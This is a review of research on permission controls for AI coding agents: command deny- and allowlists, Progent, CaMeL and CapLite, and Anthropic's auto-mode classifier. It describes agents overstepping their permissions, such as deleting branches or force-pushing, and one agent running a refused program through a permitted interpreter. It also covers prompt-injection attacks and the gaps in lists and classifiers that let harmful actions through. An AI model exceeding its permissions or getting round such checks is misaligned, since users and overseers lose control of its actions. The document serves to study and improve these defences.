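Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. For each of seven operations, such as deleting a file, the researchers took only the lists that blocked at least one way of doing it and calculated what percentage missed another way. A list counted as incomplete whether it missed one program or two hundred.

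Lists from popular projects were little better. Projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars (similar to likes) had the smallest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but the sample included only 11 lists from such projects. In every popularity group, more than 44.4% of lists were incomplete for each operation.

### Guessing what an author wanted to ban

Chen and Lin assumed that if a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, its author wants to prevent that operation. They did not interview the people who wrote the lists. They argue that someone who wants to prevent deletion will ban at least one obvious way of deleting files. They also expect authors to avoid unnecessary bans, which would get in the way of work.

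This reading is reasonable for the six rules about `.env` files, but less so for a ban on a program with many uses. Suppose a team bans `curl`, which fetches web pages, to keep its agent off the internet. Because `curl` can also save what it fetches, the method could treat the rule as an incomplete ban on creating files. The study has no category for network access, and it classifies bans on running code by the file operations that such code could perform. Some of the lists it counts as incomplete may therefore block everything they were meant to block, so the percentages could overstate how often lists fail at their purpose, even though the individual gaps are real.

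### Why lists miss commands

Chen and Lin first suggest that list authors leave out programs they don't know. They ranked programs using Debian's popularity survey and found that less popular programs were more likely to get past a list. The effect was strongest for reading, writing and creating files, and almost absent for deletion. An author may also know about an unpopular program but leave it out because they don't expect an agent to use it.

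A plausible second cause is that authors leave programs that do several jobs off their lists because people need them. The 35 programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one. This comparison doesn't establish the cause, because a program that can both read and copy files can get past lists aimed at either operation, so it would tend to get past more lists even if no author had left it out deliberately.

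Chen and Lin rejected a third explanation, that list authors miss programs whose dangerous abilities are obscure. Among programs whose short usage guide mentioned an operation, 40.1% could get past a list that targeted it, compared with 5.7% of programs whose guide didn't mention it. A gap was likely, because a program described as copying files is more likely to be able to copy them, but the result still shows that list authors could have found many of the missing commands in ordinary documentation.

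### The cost of completing a list

Someone who wanted to close the gaps would have to add this many commands for each operation:

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

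Closing every gap in a list would require adding 180 commands on average, and 603 in the worst case. This average is lower than the figure for reading alone because many lists do not target reading. The counts are for one standard Debian system, and installing more software can increase them.

A list of forbidden commands could completely ban changing permissions, at least on a machine with little software. Completely banning reading is much harder, because a great many useful programs have to read files. Banning all of them would leave a coding agent unable to work, so the rules have to apply only to particular files, and the list needs a rule for each combination of program and file.

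In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) describes a list of forbidden commands that grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The list had to keep a coding agent from reading one directory and one file while it worked on a program that simulates fluid flow. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it corrected the rules for 15 commands that had been banned for the directory and not for the file. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of protected targets, so that both get the same protection.

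Roy wanted the compiler, but not the agent, to read the protected files. Even a complete list of forbidden commands could not have expressed this, because the agent starts the compiler and a command's text doesn't show which program will use the file's contents.

The rules also blocked harmless work. Over seven weeks of ordinary research, the harness blocked 64 commands, 54 of them whole chains blocked because of one part. A typical chain would have deleted an old build folder, configured a new build and compiled the program. The rule against deletion stopped all three steps, although deleting a build folder does no harm if the agent is about to rebuild it. Roy did not count how many commands ran successfully, so these figures do not give a false-positive rate.

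### Allowlists too narrow to work with

With an allowlist, a command that nobody thought of does not run automatically. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces this principle to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 that access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion".

With three lists, however, a command missing from the allowlist usually leads to a question instead of a refusal, so a narrow allowlist causes frequent interruptions. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes preparing templates with more than 80 patterns for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting their colons, spaces and wildcards. The questions kept coming, often about chains of commands that only fetched and displayed recent changes to a project. The developer eventually replaced the patterns with a broad permission.

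Many users have done something similar. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand as of June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed general interpreters such as Python. The company doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about half did. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

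### Why an interpreter rule permits almost anything

An interpreter, such as `python`, runs programs from their source code. The rule `python *` allows `python` followed by any text, including a program or the name of a file containing one. That program can delete files, send them over the network or start other programs. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every command.

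A rule that allows an interpreter also weakens the denylist, even though the harness checks deny rules first. A Python script can get around a ban on `rm -rf` because the command that runs it contains nothing for the deny rule to match. Because of Rice's theorem, inspecting the script's code cannot always determine what it will do.

People write these rules because an agent that fixes a bug has to run the code to see whether the fix worked. Allowing only one test command is narrower than allowing an interpreter, but the tests are programs too, and the agent may be able to edit them.

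*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used an interpreter to get around an allowlist. The researchers gave six coding agents ordinary programming tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. In one run, the instructions presented an unauthorised checking program as a necessary step. The harness refused to run the program, so the agent ran it through a permitted interpreter. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the program, so the task did not require it.

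Across two tasks, allowlists cut the success rate of attempted harmful effects from 98.1% to 50.0%. Agents still met 97.7% of task requirements, down from 99.2%. The attacks' success rate with the allowlist on varied widely between agents; it was 18.3% for Qwen Code but 95.0% for gptme.

In its auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. To recognise these rules, it needs another list, of programs that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin found that this built-in list omitted one such program, a common utility, and reported the omission to Anthropic.

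### Where lists still help

A denylist can work well against a harmful command in its usual form. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, turning on denylists cut the attack success rate from 41.7% to 1.3% across four agents. The agents also met 99.8% of the task requirements, up from 94.6%. Some attacks had made the agent copy a signing key into a report it was writing, which made the report invalid, so blocking the copy also protected the agent's work.

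The evidence from the denylist tests is narrow. They used two tasks, and in one of them no attack succeeded even without a list. The attacks were also the same whether the list was on or off, so nobody had adapted them to get around it. The result is therefore compatible with Chen and Lin's, since a list full of gaps can stop a fixed attack, but only if the attack uses a listed command. The agent gptme has a built-in denylist that the researchers could not switch off, and 40.0% of the harmful effects still succeeded, about the same as for the other agents without a list.

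Lists are also predictable, and a harness can check a command against one almost instantly, without asking a person or a model. All the developers on a project can share one list. A deny rule is therefore a sensible precaution against an agent's common mistakes. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

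A deny rule is more useful if the agent has a permitted way to do the same job. For example, to restrict an agent to certain websites, Anthropic suggests banning the usual download commands and providing a web-fetching tool that accepts only approved domains. The agent then has less reason to look for another download command. It may still find one, so Anthropic recommends adding network limits outside the shell when the restriction must not be bypassed.

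## Rules over the names and arguments of tool calls

Many agents act through tools that each do one job, instead of writing shell commands. To send an email, such an agent names an operation and fills in labelled arguments:

`send_email(to="bob@example.com", subject="Lunch", body="Are you free at noon?")`

In a typed tool call like this one, each argument has a fixed type, such as text, a number or a list. A checker can read the recipient from `to`. With a shell command, it would first have to work out which program sends the mail and where that program reads the address from.

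There are also far fewer operations than shell commands. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) had only 74 tools to classify in AgentDojo, a common test environment for agents, and used fixed rules based on each tool's name and description. An engineer could also classify them by hand.

The advantage disappears if one of the tools runs programs. The call `run_shell(command="...")` has a name and a labelled argument, but the argument is free text, so checking it raises the same problems as checking against a list of forbidden commands.

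### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the permissions it needs for its job. Operating systems apply it by limiting ordinary programs' access to the machine. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that an agent can by default call any of its tools at any time, even after reading text that an attacker wrote. An agent that only has to summarise the news may therefore be able to delete files.

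Models do not reliably limit themselves to narrow tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones. Any of these tools could do the job, but six models used a broader one in more than 30% of tasks. The models with the lowest rates stayed below 10%, though they used broader tools more often after temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 used a broader tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These results are a good reason to enforce the limit outside the model.

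### How Progent's rules work

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a paper they revised in 2026, present a system that checks every tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, sets conditions on the arguments, and specifies what happens after a refusal. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. An office assistant might have these two rules:

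- Allow `send_email` when `to` ends in `@example.com`.
- Forbid `send_email` when `to` is `everyone@example.com`.

Like Claude Code, Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it blocks the call. The assistant can therefore write to Bob but not to the whole company, although that address also satisfies the allow rule. It cannot write to an outside address or delete a file, because no rule allows either. For a call with arguments $v$, the policy $P$ amounts to one formula:

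$$\Phi_P(v) = \bigwedge_{\text{forbid rules } R} \neg\, e_R(v)\ \ \wedge \bigvee_{\text{allow rules } R} e_R(v)$$

Here $e_R(v)$ means that the conditions of rule $R$ hold. Progent allows the call if no forbid rule applies and at least one allow rule does. After a refusal, the agent normally receives an error message with the reason and a suggestion to try something else. An engineer can also have Progent ask the user or end the run.

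The right permissions depend on the task, so a language model writes a new policy for each one. It works from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any text that an outsider could have written. Engineers can add permanent rules that take priority over the model's. The instructions published in an earlier version of the paper tell the model to restrict an argument only if the request states its value. If a user asks the agent to "email Alice" without giving an address, the first policy may therefore allow any recipient.

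### An email that changes the task

Sometimes the request does not reveal which permissions a task needs. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from a particular sender. The policy then has to change as the agent works:

| What the agent finds | Change to the policy | Effect on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow only a search for that email | First policy |
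| The email asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack, a messaging service | Also allow reading emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Allow Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| One of the recent emails hides an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow `send_email`, if the instruction fools the model | Expansion, needs approval |

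If the first policy were fixed, the agent could find the to-do list but not do any of the tasks on it. In the earlier version of the paper, agents that were not under attack completed 95.2% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks with no defence and 90.5% with Progent's changing policy, but only 61.9% with a fixed one.

### Checking whether permissions have grown

Before a new policy $P'$ replaces the old policy $P$, Progent determines whether it allows anything new. It uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or shows that none exist. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments $v$ that satisfy

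$$\Phi_{P'}(v) \wedge \neg\,\Phi_P(v)$$

Progent applies a policy change at once if it is a narrowing, meaning the new policy allows no tool call that the old one did not allow. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the old policy lets an agent pay the landlord up to £1,000. The solver finds no newly allowed payment if the new limit is £800, but it finds one, such as £1,100, if the new limit is £1,200. A policy that lowers the limit to £800 but also lets the agent pay a plumber counts as an expansion too, because the old policy did not allow paying the plumber. Rice's theorem does not prevent this check, because the solver compares simple conditions instead of predicting what arbitrary programs will do.

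Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals, even if hidden instructions completely mislead the model that writes the policies. But the solver compares only permissions, not the reasons for them. In the example, the legitimate to-do list and the malicious instruction both arrive by email and both lead to an expansion of permissions, so someone still has to tell them apart.

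The proof also does not show that the permitted calls are harmless. The agent in the example may send `alice` any text, because the policy does not restrict the message body. If the first policy is too broad, the proof guarantees only that it gets no broader. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that work within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one product over another, and attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

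### What Progent stopped and what it cost

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and hides malicious instructions in the data that the agent reads. When GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent in much shorter tasks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed, and handwritten rules stopped those attacks too.

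The revised paper shows utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, only in charts. The earlier version gives exact figures for AgentDojo, with slightly higher attack success:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Removing whole tools | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Progent, fixed policy | 70.1% | 57.2% | 3.8% |
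| Progent, changing policy | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

On ASB, utility fell from 72.5% to 71.0% without an attack and from 71.1% to 68.6% under attack.

The second row shows a simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. Because it ignores arguments, it has to allow emails to everyone or to no one. Progent blocked more attacks, and its task completion rate was about 10 percentage points higher when there was no attack. Under attack, the two had almost the same utility.

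In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% figure therefore mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. It is not a test of the guarantee, which does nothing if every request for more permissions succeeds. A fixed first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero.

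Automatic approval is riskier when a model writes poor policies. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them in the paper's earlier version, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 2.1% of the time with a fixed policy and 31.9% with a changing one. In the revised version, attack success stayed below 5% with every policy-writing model.

The AgentDojo tests may understate how often a user would have to approve something. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, which need approval, but the tests always allowed harmless tools that only read information, so agents did not need approval for them. The tasks were also predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

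Most of the models in these tests are now old, but Progent also reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist hidden instructions. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Progent with hand-written policies. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks.

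### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from, so it can block, for example, a call that would send private data to an address found on a web page. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot change the program.

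Xu and colleagues compared both systems on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, mostly small ones. Each model had to write its own policies or programs. The researchers also tested their own system, CapLite.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
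| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and also blocked legitimate work. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models were more likely to follow the hidden instructions and their policies did not block enough attacks to offset this.

Most of CaMeL's failures were unfinished tasks. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. Each failed program also led to up to ten rounds of repair, which helps explain the token count. Writing the program in advance is hard because the model must know the format of each tool's output before seeing any. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers therefore have to add these formats to the tools' descriptions, which is a modest, one-time job.

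Other comparisons also found large drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29.9% of tasks when there was no attack. Progent completed 60.8% and let 3.8% of attacks through. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

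CapLite uses ordinary code, rather than a model, to decide what is permitted. Before reading any data, its model must list every action that changes something. The code then checks the arguments that determine whom or what each action affects. Their values must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm them. This avoids badly written policies, but CapLite could not finish Shi and colleagues' email-and-Slack task, because the agent has to read the email to learn that it must post a message.

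### Tasks that change along the way

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test this kind of work. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, the programming site GitHub and daily life. They average 7.1 steps and 33 tools, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task requires a change of plan and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop may ask the agent to confirm a purchase with a code it has just emailed, and an agent whose defence ignores all outside instructions cannot complete the purchase.

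The table shows utility without an attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Removing whole tools | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |

CaMeL scored zero because its program was fixed before the agent learned what the task required. Removing tools at the start had a similar effect, since tools that seemed irrelevant became necessary later. Progent can change its policy, but the model struggled to set the right permissions for so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated, and towards the end of a task Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. Attacks succeeded at most 1.7% of the time under Progent, compared with 11.9% to 37.8% without a defence, but blocking that many tools would make any agent harder to hijack.

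These results overstate how much usefulness agents would lose on an ordinary mix of tasks, because the researchers chose only tasks that change along the way. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test does not show how much the user's approval would have helped. The problem also appears outside this benchmark. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that Progent's utility was 93.7% on one set of tasks but 69.2% on another, and attributed the gap to a structural limitation of allowlists.

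Newer models may also have less to gain from such a defence. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of tasks under AgentDyn's standard attack, which succeeded 0.9% of the time. Attacks that Li and colleagues tailored to the benchmark succeeded 3.0% of the time. However, they consider existing attacks weak against recent models, so a low success rate on this test does not show that a model would resist a determined attacker.

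### Structured actions on a real computer

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) applied similar rules to an agent with access to a Windows computer. The agent can submit an ordinary command or a structured action made up of an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. A gate outside the model then allows the action, denies it or asks for approval. The last setup in this table adds a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files the agent can change.

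| Setup | Forbidden actions that got through | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full gate | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full gate and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The sandbox accounts for 27 of the 106 additional actions that the complete system stopped, about a quarter. It also stopped three quarters of the actions that got past the full gate. Jing counted every request for approval as granted, so the gate would do better if a careful person answered them.

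The fall to 7.7% is weak evidence about structured actions, because most of the attempts were ordinary commands. A version of the gate that accepted only structured actions let through 4 of 18 attempts (22.2%), but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 45%.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 suitable attempts against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model had predicted none of those five.

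Typed arguments can also leave out something important, such as the contents of a script that an action names only by its path. Someone can change the script without changing the path. Jing's gate therefore records a fingerprint of the file it approved. Checking that fingerprint again just before the script runs raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

All six denials of harmless tasks came from the sandbox. The gate allowed changes in both the working folder and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed them only in the working folder, so it refused some tasks that the gate had approved. Jing recommends giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundary.

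## A second model that judges each action

A rule about a tool call's arguments can restrict an agent to emailing Alice, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted that email sent. Makers of coding agents have mostly left that decision to the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve.

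In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether to allow an action instead of leaving the decision to the user. Auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans in August and is now the usual starting mode on all of them, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that only read or search, and commands that the user's narrower allow rules permit. These run without review. The second contains edits to files in the project folder, and these also run without review because developers can inspect them later with version control. The third contains everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, and these go to the classifier.

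The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same text with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few incur the cost and delay of the second.

In both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. An agent might use its explanations to persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe, and a web page returned by a tool could contain instructions aimed at the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real mistakes when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things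 that users had plainly asked for.

Without the results, the classifier cannot tell where the agent got a name that the user never mentioned. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", it may have found that name in a list or made it up.

### A ban written in prose

The classifier's rules are ordinary sentences. When auto mode came out, it had more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

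- Destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- Weakening security, for example by turning off logging.
- Trusting something without good reason, for example by running code from an unknown project or searching for passwords that might work.
- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing a shared system or cancelling a job that the agent didn't start.

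Exceptions cover harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. The classifier also needs a definition of "outside". By default, it treats only the project's own repository, where its code and history are stored, as trusted. Companies can mark their own servers and storage as trusted by describing them in plain sentences.

The ban is meant to be semantic, so Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the program. If the agent chains several commands, the classifier should treat the chain as one action. It should therefore judge a Python script that deletes a folder the same way it would judge an `rm` command that does so. But the classifier only estimates what the program will do, and it can be wrong.

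### What "clean up old branches" permits

A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist on a developer's own computer, a shared server, or both. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them.

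Predicting the effect of this command is fairly easy, because the selected branches will disappear from the server. It is harder to determine whether the user permitted it, because the request leaves at least three questions open:

| Question | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the branches? | On the user's computer | On the shared server too |
| Whose are they? | The user's | Anyone's |
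| What counts as old? | Work already merged into the project | Anything untouched for a month |

These answers combine into eight instructions, and the user's four words fit all of them. Even a checker with complete information about the server could not determine which one the user meant.

When it is unclear whether the user authorised an action, Anthropic wants the classifier to block it. The classifier should treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a vague request to tidy up does not cover a mass deletion. It should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. A user who did want every old branch deleted from the server therefore has to repeat the request more precisely.

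Agents often guess when a request is vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five agent-model combinations on 2,208 wordings of 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches. No gate reviewed the agents' actions. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination.

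Agents respect limits better when the prompt states them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Code never exceeded its permission in a set of scenarios whose prompts stated what it was allowed to do. When they removed only that statement, it exceeded its permission in 17.1% of the same scenarios.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls from its own employees' work, on real cases of agents overstepping, and on invented attempts to send data outside:

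| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage stopped.

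The miss rate of 17% means about nine of the 52 actions were missed. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted it. In one type of case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In another, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

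A false-positive rate of 0.4% is low for a single call but adds up over a long task. Over 500 harmless calls, the expected number of false blocks and the chance of at least one are

$$500 \times 0.004 = 2, \qquad 1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 87\%,$$

if the errors are independent. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 42 of the 500. If every block ended the session, hardly any long task would finish unattended.

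Auto mode instead tells the agent why it refused the action, and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After a false block, the agent usually needs one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

False blocks are probably not independent. If they were, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts, and auto mode would hardly need a limit for them. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's server, for example, may block every attempt to use it. Many sessions then have no false blocks, while a few have one after another until someone adds the server to the trusted list.

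Letting the agent try again also gives harmful actions more chances to get through. If an agent keeps proposing variants of a harmful action, and each independently has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that one does so before the third refusal is $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%. Similar variants would probably get similar verdicts, which would lower this figure, but the safeguard still depends heavily on the agent obeying the instruction not to get around the block.

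### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested auto mode on cases where it was hard to tell what the user had permitted. The team wrote 128 prompts, most of them deliberately ambiguous, about deleting branches and stored files, cancelling jobs and restarting services. One prompt named the exact job to cancel, while a vaguer version said only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". They decided in advance which items each prompt authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and whether the item belonged to a test or a production system.

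The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. An action counted as unauthorised if it affected anything outside the permitted set.

| | All actions | Reviewed by the classifier | File edits, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 253 | 160 | 93 |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 51 of 51 (100%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

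The file edits made up 36.8% of all actions and belonged to the second tier, so the classifier never received them. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the file instead. This had the same effect in the simulation as the command, though the agent was not trying to evade the classifier.

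This gap may be smaller in practice. On a real cloud service, removing a line from a local file deletes nothing until another program applies the change. The agent would usually start that program with a shell command, which the classifier reviews. The gap remains for projects that keep important data in their own folder or whose edited files are picked up automatically by another program.

The agent deleted branches only with commands that the classifier reviewed, so the unreviewed edits do not explain the results for branches. The classifier still missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions and blocked 2 of 10 authorised ones. Ji and colleagues observed that it rarely flagged a command to delete one named branch but applied more scrutiny to commands that deleted several. A command to delete someone else's branch looks just like a command to delete the user's own, and the classifier does not receive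 the list that would show whose branch it is.

The classifier also blocked more authorised actions on production systems (34.8%) than on less important ones (9.2%), while its overall miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from restarting services.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% do not contradict each other. Anthropic collected overeager actions that happened by accident in ordinary work and that people recognised as mistakes. Ji and colleagues' test put permitted and forbidden items side by side under similar names, so the right answer depended on small details of ownership and scope. The false-positive rates differ because most commands in ordinary work are plainly harmless, while nearly every command in the test deleted, cancelled or restarted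 something. A company whose agents mostly edit code should expect results closer to Anthropic's, while one whose agents maintain shared systems should worry more about the test's results.

The test was small, with one run per prompt. Another language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. When the agent retried a wrongly blocked command, each attempt counted as a separate false block, which inflated the false-block figure for service restarts.

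### Harm that the command does not reveal

A classifier told to judge an action's real effect can do so only as well as its information allows. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing the files a build has produced. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it might remove only the build folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

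The tests of auto mode used a different agent model and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product most people use. On 682 tasks that an agent could easily complete in a harmful way, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless. The runs with no approval step used different software around the agent, which could account for part of the differences in harm.

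Wu and colleagues propose an alternative, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. A model then receives a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When they replaced the classifier in Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent and judging model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden dangers and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the other set.

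Without the report, the judging model could reduce harm only by also blocking 61.8% of the harmless programs, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. It would not suit actions meant to change an outside system.

### Would a person have caught it?

Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic. The contrast is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

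Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

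| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The experiment is strong evidence that routine prompts protect people poorly, but it does not show how auto mode compares with a careful owner. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own data at risk, which may have made them less attentive, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment did not test cases where it is doubtful whether an action was permitted, which cause most of the classifier's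 misses. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused. In its March article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

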